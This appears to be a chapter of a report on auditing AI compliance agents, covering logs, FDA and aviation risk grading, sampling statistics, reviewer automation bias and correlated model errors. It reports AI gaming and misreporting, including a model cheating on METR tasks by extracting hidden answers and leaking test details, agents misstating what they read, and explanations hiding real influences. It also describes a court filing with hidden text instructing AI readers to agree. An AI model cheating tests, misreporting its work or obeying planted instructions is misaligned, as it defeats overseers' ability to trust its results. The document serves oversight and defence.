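The log has to include the model's actual outputs, because running the same prompt again may give a different answer. It also needs the full inputs and outputs of each action. If an entry reads only "queried the invoice database", a reviewer can't tell whether the agent asked for all sites or only two.

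A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose company policy requires a manager to approve every emission factor before use. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can determine from it whether the agent followed the policy. Nian and colleagues classify such cases as "undecidable", a separate result from "comply" and "violate". They also point out that a log may not show whether a step never took place or took place unrecorded. Entries that mark the start and end of each phase would help.

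Failed attempts belong in the log because they can change how an auditor interprets a success. In one example, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version and a person approved the second. Without those entries, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had followed the process or bypassed it.

The Deloitte case had a gap of this kind. Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the nature and cause of the errors. Rishniw replied that Deloitte had never told her department that generative AI was the cause. A time-stamped record of what Deloitte disclosed and who received it would have settled the dispute.

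Detailed logs may contain patient records or trade secrets, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, and keeping the full text in a separate store with tighter access. A hash can later confirm that a document is the original, but nobody can recover the document from it, so the organisation must keep the original for as long as someone might need to audit the work.

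Reconstructing events without a log is much less reliable. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words to help an auditor later tell which agent wrote which part of a text. When all agent names were removed, the method identified the right agent only about 22% to 24% of the time. It also cannot show whether the agents followed a policy.

### A model's account of its own work

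An agent's explanation of how it reached its answer is no substitute for the log. The explanation will usually be clear and plausible, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text. Like the invented design review in the Idaho drafts, "I checked the invoices for every site" is a likely sentence at the end of an emissions calculation, whether or not the agent opened every file.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out what influenced the answer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

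A log of the agent's actions is better evidence because the surrounding software writes it as the actions happen, and the model cannot reword it. If the agent claims to have read 24 invoices and the log shows that it opened 19, the reviewer knows the claim is false. The log can show that the agent opened a file, but not that the contents affected the answer. One way to test that is to change the file and run the task again, just as the rule was deleted in the tests of compliance verdicts.

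The written reasoning is still worth keeping because a reviewer can use it to find steps that need checking. A note such as "no invoice for the cold store, so I will leave it out" would be very useful to an auditor. But the agent may also leave out a site without noting it.

### A complete log of a wrong answer

Even if the food company's agent kept a perfect log, with every field in the table and an unbroken hash chain, the total would still leave out the leased cold store. An auditor asking the four source questions would not find the omission either, because nothing is wrong with the invoices the agent cited. The auditor would still have to compare the log's list of files with the lease register.

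Logs also don't show why things happened. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hospital system where staff used an AI assistant to draft visit notes, and patients' follow-up care was later delayed. An audit trail could show that someone changed the assistant's prompt template in the week before the delays began, but not that the change caused them, because a staff shortage in the same week might have had the same effect. Investigators would still have to read the patients' charts and compare clinics that used the new template with those that did not.

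## Setting an acceptable error rate and testing for it

An audit trail helps someone check a single piece of work, but an organisation that gives an agent hundreds of files also needs to know how often the agent gets them wrong. It should set an acceptable error rate before testing the agent, because people who have seen the results tend to find reasons to accept them. The limit depends on how people will use the output. An agent that suggests which pump logs an inspector should read first can be allowed far more mistakes than one that decides which logs nobody will read.

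### Grading the risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a seven-step procedure for matching the tests to the risk. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI models whose output supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The steps are shown here for an agent that checks reactor pump logs for a regulator.

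| Step | For the pump agent |
|---|---|
| **1. Define the question** | Did the operator test the pump on time and at the required flow? |
| **2. Define the context of use** | The agent reads every log, and an inspector reads only those it fails |
| **3. Assess the risk** | High, because nobody looks at the logs that pass and a failed pump could harm people nearby |
| **4. Plan the tests** | Which logs to test on, who labels them and how many false passes to allow |
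| **5. Carry out the plan** | Run the agent on the test logs |
| **6. Document the results** | The error counts and every departure from the plan |
| **7. Decide whether the model is adequate** | Accept it for this use, change something or reject it |

The context of use is the model's specific role in answering the question, including whether other evidence will also be used. The risk in step 3 combines model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

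FDA illustrates these factors with two hypothetical cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model-based camera system checks the fill volume of each vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is high, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. This makes the model's influence low and the risk medium.

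A company can therefore reduce its risk rating by adding other evidence, even though a wrong decision would do as much harm as before. The lower rating is justified only if that evidence would reveal the model's mistakes. If one vial in 10,000 is underfilled, measuring 20 vials from each batch will almost never find it, so the camera is in effect the only check on that vial. An inspector who reads the agent's summary of a pump log instead of the log itself is also unlikely to catch the agent's mistakes.

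For step 4, FDA asks companies to test the model on data not used to develop it and to give a confidence interval with every performance figure. If a person will work with the model, the test should cover the two together. High-risk models need stricter pass marks, but the draft sets none, so companies have to propose their own and discuss them with the agency. A company whose model falls short can add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce controls, change the model or give up that use.

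A good result applies only to the use that the company tested. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing*, the FDA takes the same view of laboratory methods that replace animal tests, warning that a method's appearance in one past review does not amount to general approval. Likewise, a regulator that has tested an agent on pump logs would have to test it again before using it on containment leak tests.

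### Status and scope of the FDA draft

The guidance is not binding, and FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in mid-2026. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* also lists it as not yet final. The commissioner who promoted AI at the agency and the chief AI officer have both left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that it is unclear who now leads this work.

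The FDA's drug centre updated its plans for the year in July to include guidance on assuring AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). ICH M15, an international guideline on the use of models in drug development, became final in January and covers AI models (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences*).

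FDA's draft guidance excludes AI that companies use for "operational efficiencies", such as drafting a regulatory submission, but only if the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A model that reformats a reference list clearly falls outside the guidance, but one that summarises a trial's side effects is harder to classify because it could omit a serious one. FDA encourages companies to ask if they are unsure.

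In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper with a different way to grade the risk of medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper keeps the consequence of an error but replaces influence with what the device does, from supplying information to acting on its own. Influence is probably the better measure for audit work, because an agent that only writes "met" or "not met" takes no action but has very high influence if nobody looks at anything else.

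### Aviation's rule for unverified tools

Aviation starts with a simpler question, whether anyone verifies a tool's output. DO-178C, the standard manufacturers follow for aircraft software, requires them to qualify a software tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step the standard requires and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for its job. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how to do this at five levels, of which level 1 is the strictest.

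The level depends on the harm that a failure of the aircraft software could cause and on what the tool could do wrong:

| What the tool could do | Failure could be catastrophic | Failure would be minor |
|---|---|---|
| **Put an error into the software** | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| **Miss an error, when its results also justify skipping other work** | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| **Miss an error** | Level 5 | Level 5 |

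These standards do not cover compliance agents, but their logic applies fairly well to them. An agent that drafts a safety report would need qualifying unless an engineer checks every claim against its source. Checking a sample or only reading for sense would not be enough. The FDA's vial camera would probably need qualifying too, because people measure only some of the vials, so the aviation rule is stricter in that case.

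Aviation standards are more lenient towards tools that miss errors than towards tools that introduce them, presumably because an error has to exist before a tool can miss it, and other checks may still find it. An agent that audits pump logs may be the only check, in which case its false passes are as serious as errors in a draft. A regulator should therefore be wary of copying the bottom row of the table.

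### From an error rate to a sample size

A low error rate can still leave errors in most documents. If each of n claims has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that a document contains at least one error is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A safety report with 500 claims and an error rate of 0.2% per claim would contain one error on average. If errors are independent, the probability that the report contains at least one is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

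A team can test whether an agent meets such a limit by checking a random sample of its claims. Suppose it checks 300 and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because an agent that errs occasionally will sometimes produce 300 correct claims in a row. The usual upper bound is the error rate at which a sample with no errors would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 for the error rate p gives about 1%. For larger samples with no errors, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of claims checked.

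| Error rate | Chance of an error in 500 claims | Error-free claims needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 99% | 300 |
| **0.2%** | 63% | 1,500 |
| **0.05%** | 22% | 6,000 |
| **0.01%** | 5% | 30,000 |

A team that wanted 95% of its reports to be free of errors would therefore have to check about 30,000 claims without finding an error. Even the test with 1,500 claims is hard to pass. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of getting through it without an error. If the team finds one error, it needs a sample of about 2,400 claims to show that the error rate is within the same limit. Before testing, the team has to choose the sample size and the number of errors it will allow, because a team that keeps sampling until it finds a long run of correct claims can make almost any agent pass.

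Testing alone can't show that the most serious failures are rare enough. US aviation rules aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Demonstrating that by testing would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft, so engineers also have to rely on design and independent backups. A team whose agent drafts safety limits has a similar problem, and it is usually easier to check every limit against its source than to prove that the agent almost never gets one wrong.

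### Clustered errors

These sample sizes depend on the errors being independent, but an agent's errors often come in groups. An agent that opens a superseded design document, for example, may get five values wrong in the same report. If errors always came in groups of five and the average rate stayed at 0.2%, about 18% of reports would contain errors instead of 63%, but each affected report would contain at least five.

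Clustering also makes a sample less informative, because the second claim from a report partly repeats what the team learned from the first. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of claims sampled from each report. ρ measures how strongly errors in the same report go together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if all the claims in a report are right or wrong together. With ρ at 0.1, three ways of drawing 1,500 error-free claims give quite different bounds:

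| Claims sampled | Effective sample | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **1 from each of 1,500 reports** | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| **5 from each of 300 reports** | 1,071 | 0.3% |
| **30 from each of 50 reports** | 385 | 0.8% |

If errors within a report were perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the 50 reports would count as only 50 observations and the upper bound would be almost 6%. The team can't measure how strongly errors cluster from a sample without errors, so it has to assume a value for ρ or estimate it from earlier mistakes. If the team doesn't know ρ, sampling a few claims from each of many reports is safer.

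The sample should cover many source documents as well as many reports. One misread table of emission factors would affect every report that uses it, so spreading the sample across reports does not help if they all share a source.

### A separate sample for severe errors

An overall error rate counts a wrong safety limit the same as a misspelt building name, although the safety limit matters far more. If 2% of the claims in a set of reports are safety limits, a random sample of 1,500 claims would contain about 30 of them. If all 1,500 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.2% for all claims but 9.5% for safety limits. These bounds are consistent because an agent that got 9% of safety limits wrong would add only 0.18 percentage points to the overall error rate.

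The team should therefore decide before the test which errors are severe, and draw a separate sample of the claims where they could occur. Showing that fewer than 1% of safety limits are wrong takes a sample of about 300 limits. For an agent that judges evidence, the separate sample should contain only cases that fail the requirement, because only those can produce a false pass. If 2% of pump logs show a breach, a random sample of 1,500 logs would again contain only about 30 useful cases. Inspectors could add breaches from past years, as long as they do not use the enlarged sample to estimate what share of the agent's alarms are false. That share rises when the events are rare, as it did for precursors in incident reports.

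### Building a reference set

A reference set for the pump agent should resemble the regulator's real files, with faint scans, blank fields, amended licences and dates written in different formats. If a team uses only tidy or invented files, the agent will probably perform better in the test than at work.

At least two experts should then label each file, following written instructions and without seeing the agent's answer or each other's. A third can settle disagreements, but the team should keep the original labels so it can report how often the experts disagreed. In its draft, the FDA similarly asks companies to explain how they created their labels and how well the labelling method performs.

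Errors in the experts' labels matter when the acceptable error rate is very low. If the experts label 1% of 1,500 claims wrongly, a perfect agent would appear to have made 15 errors, while a limit of 0.2% allows only 3. The team therefore has to recheck every case where the agent and the experts differ, and should also recheck some where they agree. Rechecking only the differences can lower the agent's error count but never raise it, because mistakes that the agent and the experts share stay hidden.

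Published tests contain many such errors. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser's team dropped those tasks, accuracy rose significantly across the agents. The agents also looked less overconfident, because some of their correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

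Experts sometimes disagree because the rule leaves room for judgement, not because someone mislabelled the case. Two inspectors may read the same file and differ on whether "technician on leave" is an adequate reason for a late test. If they disagree on 8% of such cases, an error limit of 0.2% has no clear meaning for this question. The limit still makes sense for dates and flow readings, where experts can settle a dispute by checking the record. The team can set a strict limit for those and score the disputed judgements separately, for example by measuring how many the agent refers to a person.

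### Planting known errors

Real files may contain too few errors for a good test, and nobody knows about the ones the experts missed. A team can therefore plant errors in copies of the files. In the pump logs, it might change a flow reading from 42 to 38 litres per second, remove the recorded reason for a late test or replace the licence with a superseded version. For an emissions report, it could delete the invoices for one site to see whether the agent notices that the site is missing.

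Suppose the team plants 60 errors and the agent finds 51 of them. Its recall is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 92%. If the agent also finds 17 real errors in the same files, there are probably about 20 in total (17 / 0.85), so about three remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are often harder. People tend to plant clean, isolated errors, while a real error may appear consistently in several documents because someone copied it.

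It helps to base planted errors on mistakes that the agent or its users have made before, and to report recall for each kind of error. An agent that catches all the altered figures and none of the missing records could have an overall recall of 85% if most of the planted errors were altered figures. The team also has to keep the altered copies separate from the live records.

### Consistency across repeated runs

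The same agent can give different answers to the same question, so one run per file may be misleading. Consider two agents that each check 100 pump logs five times:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | Right on the same 80 logs every time, wrong on the other 20 | Right on every log in four runs out of five |
| **Average accuracy** | 80% | 80% |
| **Logs right in all five runs** | 80 | 0 |
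| **Logs right in at least one run** | 80 | 100 |
| **Outcome consistency** | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent got task t right. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Agent B would be a nuisance for an auditor, because an operator who failed the audit could ask for another run and would probably get a different verdict. Crowell & Moring point out that drug regulators expect the same data and method to give the same result. In this example, though, taking the majority verdict of five runs would make B right on every log, at five times the cost. Repeating the runs would not correct agent A's errors, and their consistency might even make them look more trustworthy. Those errors are still worth studying,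 because the 20 logs may have something in common, such as handwritten dates. If so, the team could send all such logs to a person.

Repeated runs cannot replace a larger sample. Running an agent five times on 300 claims gives 1,500 results, but an agent that misreads a table in one run will often misread it in the others.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They ran each task five times and turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed data formats.

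Accuracy rose much more than reliability over this period. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed on some runs of a task they could solve, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but rewording an instruction still caused problems for many. The Idaho team saw a similar effect when adding "in psig" to a question turned a correct answer into wrong ones.

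The researchers also asked each agent how confident it was. Newer models were generally better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. On GAIA, however, the agents had not become noticeably better at giving higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones, and some recent models were worse. This second ability matters more for deciding what to review. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which answers to check.

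The study is limited as evidence about compliance work because neither of its two benchmarks involves auditing, and a language model judged whether the agents had broken rules. The consistency measure also depends partly on accuracy: an agent that is right 95% of the time cannot score below 0.81. Much of the gap between accuracy and consistency could therefore close as agents approach perfect scores. But on tasks where agents still fail fairly often, the finding is a good reason not to infer consistency from average accuracy.

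Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one score but report safety violations separately, because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rejects a composite score. It recommends setting a minimum result for each measure before testing, and doing more runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. Separate minimums suit regulators better, because excellent consistency shouldn't make up for a high rate of false passes.

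The required level of reliability should also depend on how much the agent does alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, as Rabanser and colleagues observe, but would be unacceptable working by itself.

### Inspecting the answers behind a score

An agent can also get a good score without doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time.

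GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
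|---|---|---|
| **Count it as failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Leave those attempts out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count it as success** | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

An automatic scorer that checked only whether the submission passed would have produced the figure in the last row, which is about 24 times the figure in the first. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, so it was not a neutral choice.

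METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. That caveat matters less here than it would for a favourable result, since OpenAI had little to gain from a report that its model cheated.

A compliance agent could take similar shortcuts if the test allows them. If the expert labels for the pump logs are in a folder the agent can search, it may find them, copy the verdicts and get a perfect score. The team should store the labels where the agent cannot reach them, give it read-only access as in a live audit, and read the agent's logs from some runs that passed as well as those that failed.

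Testers should look just as carefully for unintended shortcuts. An agent might pass a log because the operator has a good reputation or because the file name contains "approved", without opening the test sheets. A simple way to check is to delete the evidence and run the case again, as in the earlier tests of compliance verdicts.

### Retesting after a change

A test result describes one version of a system, much of which can change. The supplier may replace the model, staff may edit the prompt, or an operator may introduce a new log form that puts the flow reading in a different column. The new form is an example of data drift, where new inputs differ from those the team used to develop or test the system.

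For models in long-term use, such as those in drug manufacturing, FDA recommends monitoring performance and deciding in advance what will trigger a new test. How much of the original testing a company repeats depends on the risk and on how much the change affects performance. For the pump agent, a plan might look like this:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| **New model or model version** | The full reference set, the planted errors and the repeated runs |
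| **Edited prompt or search settings** | The full reference set, with extra cases of the kind that the edit concerns |
| **Amended licence condition** | New labels for the affected cases, then a test on those cases |
| **New log form** | A fresh sample of files that use the form |
| **No known change** | A small random sample every month |

The monthly sample catches unannounced changes. A supplier can update a model without changing its name, so the organisation should ask for a fixed version where it can.

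Comparing total scores before and after a change can hide new problems. Suppose the old version got 30 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new version gets 25 wrong. The team compares the answers case by case and finds that the new version fixed 18 errors and introduced 13. With so few differences, the improvement could easily be due to chance. If 9 of the new errors are false passes and only 2 of the fixed ones were, the new version is probably more dangerous despite its better total.

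The reference set also becomes less useful each time someone adjusts a prompt to correct errors found with it, because the prompt gradually fits those particular files. The team can use one set of files for everyday adjustments and save another for the final decision on each new version. The team must replace the second set from time to time, and pay experts to label new files for as long as the organisation uses the agent.

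## Review by people and by other models

An organisation can use a tested error rate to estimate how many mistakes a report contains, but not to identify which claims are wrong. A reviewer, who may be a colleague or a second model, has to find those. Reviewers also miss errors, and most of the experiments measuring how many they miss were done in education and medicine rather than audit.

### What experts catch

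*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could catch errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers planted errors of two, three or four points in some of the ratings. The experts scored their agreement with each rating, and a score of 2 or less counted as catching the error.

| Size of planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| **2 points** | 29% |
| **3 points** | 41% |
| **4 points** | 55% |
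| **All planted errors** | 44% |

The experts also rejected 10% of the correct ratings. Such false alarms are a bigger problem when few claims are wrong. At the same rates, someone reviewing 1,000 claims, 10 of them wrong, would catch four or five of the errors and object to 99 correct claims. After a few weeks of this, many reviewers would probably stop objecting.

The experts had more doubts than the 44% suggests. In comparisons between a planted error and a correct rating, they agreed less with the error 77% of the time. A review form on which reviewers rate their confidence in each claim could therefore record doubts that are lost when the only options are "approve" and "reject".

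### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. An auditor makes an error of commission by signing off a pump log that the agent passed, even though the test sheet shows too little flow. If the agent does not list the cold store and the auditor therefore never asks about it, that is an error of omission.

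*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
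|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not apply directly to audit work, because the AI product was simulated and an auditor can often settle a question by opening a record.

Rare errors probably make the bias worse. If an agent is wrong on one claim in 500, a reviewer who accepts everything will be right 499 times, and nearly every careful check will confirm what the agent wrote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. The report also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took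 extra effort. A form that requires three extra fields for every objection will therefore discourage objections.

A language model writes wrong claims as smoothly as right ones, so reviewers lose the warning that muddled writing often gives when a human writer is tired or confused. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this effect as plausible but not directly tested. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong answers, so asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable remedy.

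Other evidence suggests that professionals resist the bias better than these results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used crowd workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a classifier could not tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though it does not show whether the physicians would have noticed a wrong summary.

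People can also reject good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. An auditor with a difficult case may behave like the experts in these studies, while one approving hundreds of similar pump logs may behave more like the crowd workers.

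### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a draft has 10 errors and a reviewer finds 80% of them, leaving 2 on average. If a second reviewer also has an 80% detection rate and the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second finds 80% of the remaining errors, leaving 0.4 on average. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the second finds none of the remaining 2.

Real reviewers usually fall somewhere between these cases. If each misses a share m of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

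m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Errors left of 10 | Chance that the draft still has an error |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.4 | 34% |
| **0.21** | 0.7 | 53% |
| **0.5** | 1.2 | 72% |
| **1** | 2.0 | 89% |

The last column assumes that the reviewers' chance of catching one error does not depend on whether they catch another. Even with two independent reviewers, about a third of such drafts would go out with at least one error.

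### Using another model as the reviewer

The 0.21 in the table comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). It is the average correlation between the errors of pairs of judges in a group of ten language models. By the formula for clustered errors, ten such judges provide about as much information as three or four independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

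*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much the same with multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was greater between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. A stronger second model may therefore add less than its test scores suggest. Suppose two strong models each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. Of 1,000 errors, about 55 get past both. If the second model is replaced by a weaker reviewer that misses 20% of errors, but independently of the first model, only about 20 get past both.

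A second AI judge may repeat the first one's errors even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to a high level of effort, and combining the two kinds of judge gained little. One possible cause is that the models learned similar habits in training. Another is that human raters follow unwritten conventions, in which case adding those conventions to the instructions would help more than adding another judge.

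In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) shows that several AI systems together can catch more errors than any one of them alone. He planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had several models and two commercial review tools look for them. The worst system caught 30 errors and the best caught 71. The other systems found 22 of the 29 that the best one missed, bringing the total to 93. The 7 errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not measure false positives, so a system that objected to almost everything would have scored well. Anyone who combines systems also has to sort through the false alarms from all of them.

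A document can also contain instructions aimed at the reviewing model. TechRadar's *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right* mentions a litigant in Connecticut who hid text in a court filing that instructed any AI reading it to agree with his argument. A judge found the text by accident after noticing odd gaps in the document. The court did not use AI to review filings, but a regulator that does so would need to remove hidden text first. The same instructions could also mislead a second model that reads the file.

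### Making misses less alike

Giving the second reviewer different evidence is often the most effective change. Even a capable model will miss the food company's cold store again if it checks the emissions against the same invoices, but a weak model could find it in the lease register.

It also helps if reviewers use different methods. One can start from the draft and look for support for each claim, while the other starts from the requirements and looks for each item in the draft. The second reviewer is more likely to notice an omission, because the missing item is on the list of requirements.

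Deterministic checks, which use ordinary code and give the same result every time, fail for different reasons than a language model does. The number search described earlier makes mistakes, but a language model is unlikely to make the same ones.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which errors they share. A team could do the same with its human reviewers by giving two of them the same 50 labelled cases. If each reviewer misses 10 errors and 8 of those are the same, the team should not count their reviews as two independent checks.

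### Review designs

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Read everything** | No claim goes unread | Slow, and attention fades |
| **Check by risk** | More time for the claims that matter most | Misses errors in claims rated low-risk |
| **Judge first, then see the AI's answer** | The AI cannot shape the reviewer's first view | Takes nearly as long as working without AI |
| **Plant errors** | Measures what reviewers catch | Real errors may be harder to find |

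Checking every claim suits short documents and those where any error could be serious. For a report with 500 claims, including 50 safety limits, a reviewer could instead check all 50 limits and a random 50 of the other claims, which takes a fifth of the time. If the other 450 claims contain nine errors, the random sample has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. An error in the sample is a reason to read the rest. Sampling will therefore probably reveal a draft with many errors, but it can miss the errors in a draft that has only a few.

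Letting the AI choose what to review carries a similar risk. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in a US food benefit programme. Its main case assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and staff correct 80% of the real errors flagged, so 64% are fixed. When AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it when staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. Reviewing some unflagged cases made the programme less dependent on the AI. Because the rates are assumptions, the simulation is useful for comparing designs but does not predict results.

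Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer have their own answer to defend. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the US Military Academy identified something, saw an AI suggestion and could then change their answer. The researchers recorded 143 switches to a wrong suggestion in one group (9.0%) and 20 in the other (3.9%). No participants saw the suggestion first, so the experiment can't show how much the order helped. Reviewers of the output from the UK's Consult tool saw its themes from the start and left most of them unchanged. Judging first is probably worth the time for a sample of cases and for questions such as whether a reason is "adequate", but it makes little sense for copying a date.

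Planted errors can measure a reviewer's vigilance as well as an agent's recall. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 39% to 78%, so a manager would need several months of results to rank individual reviewers fairly. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. Somebody must keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the document goes out.

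### When checking uses up the time saved

Analysts estimated that Idaho's AI draft would save about 50% of the writing time, but they did not time the checking. Suppose a chapter with 400 claims takes 100 hours to write by hand and 10 hours to review, or 110 hours in total. With an agent, staff spend 5 hours preparing the draft and 10 hours correcting errors, and they also check every claim against its source.

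| Minutes to check each claim | Hours of checking | Total hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 20 | 35 | 75 |
| **6** | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| **15** | 100 | 115 | −5 |

The saving disappears if review takes about 14 minutes a claim. Three minutes may be realistic if the software displays the cited passage beside the claim, but not if the reviewer has to search thousands of pages or read most of the sources to decide whether the draft left something out. The saving also shrinks if the draft has so many errors that the reviewer has to rewrite it.

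A reviewer who spends one minute on each claim will appear to save more time but will miss more errors. Time savings are therefore hard to interpret without measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch. ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* reports that finance teams spend 26% of their week checking AI output, according to a survey of 270 chief financial officers by Datarails, which sells finance software. Even with that much checking, the teams could still save time overall if the work took much longer before they used AI.

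### Surveys of unchecked output

Several surveys in 2026 asked whether people check AI output. *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) covers one by Enhesa, which sells regulatory information. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* covers one by the research company GWI. TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* covers one by O'Reilly, which sells training. Under30CEO's *AI Guardrails Lag as 62% See Errors Reach Clients* describes a poll by Macabacus, which sells review tools.

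| Sponsor | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Enhesa** | Compliance, safety, legal and sustainability staff at multinationals | 40% of compliance teams act on AI guidance "always or often" without expert review |
| **GWI** | UK business leaders | 29% verify AI output most of the time; 36% cross-check it with another AI tool |
| **O'Reilly** | 2,000 UK workers | 24% verify AI answers before going ahead |
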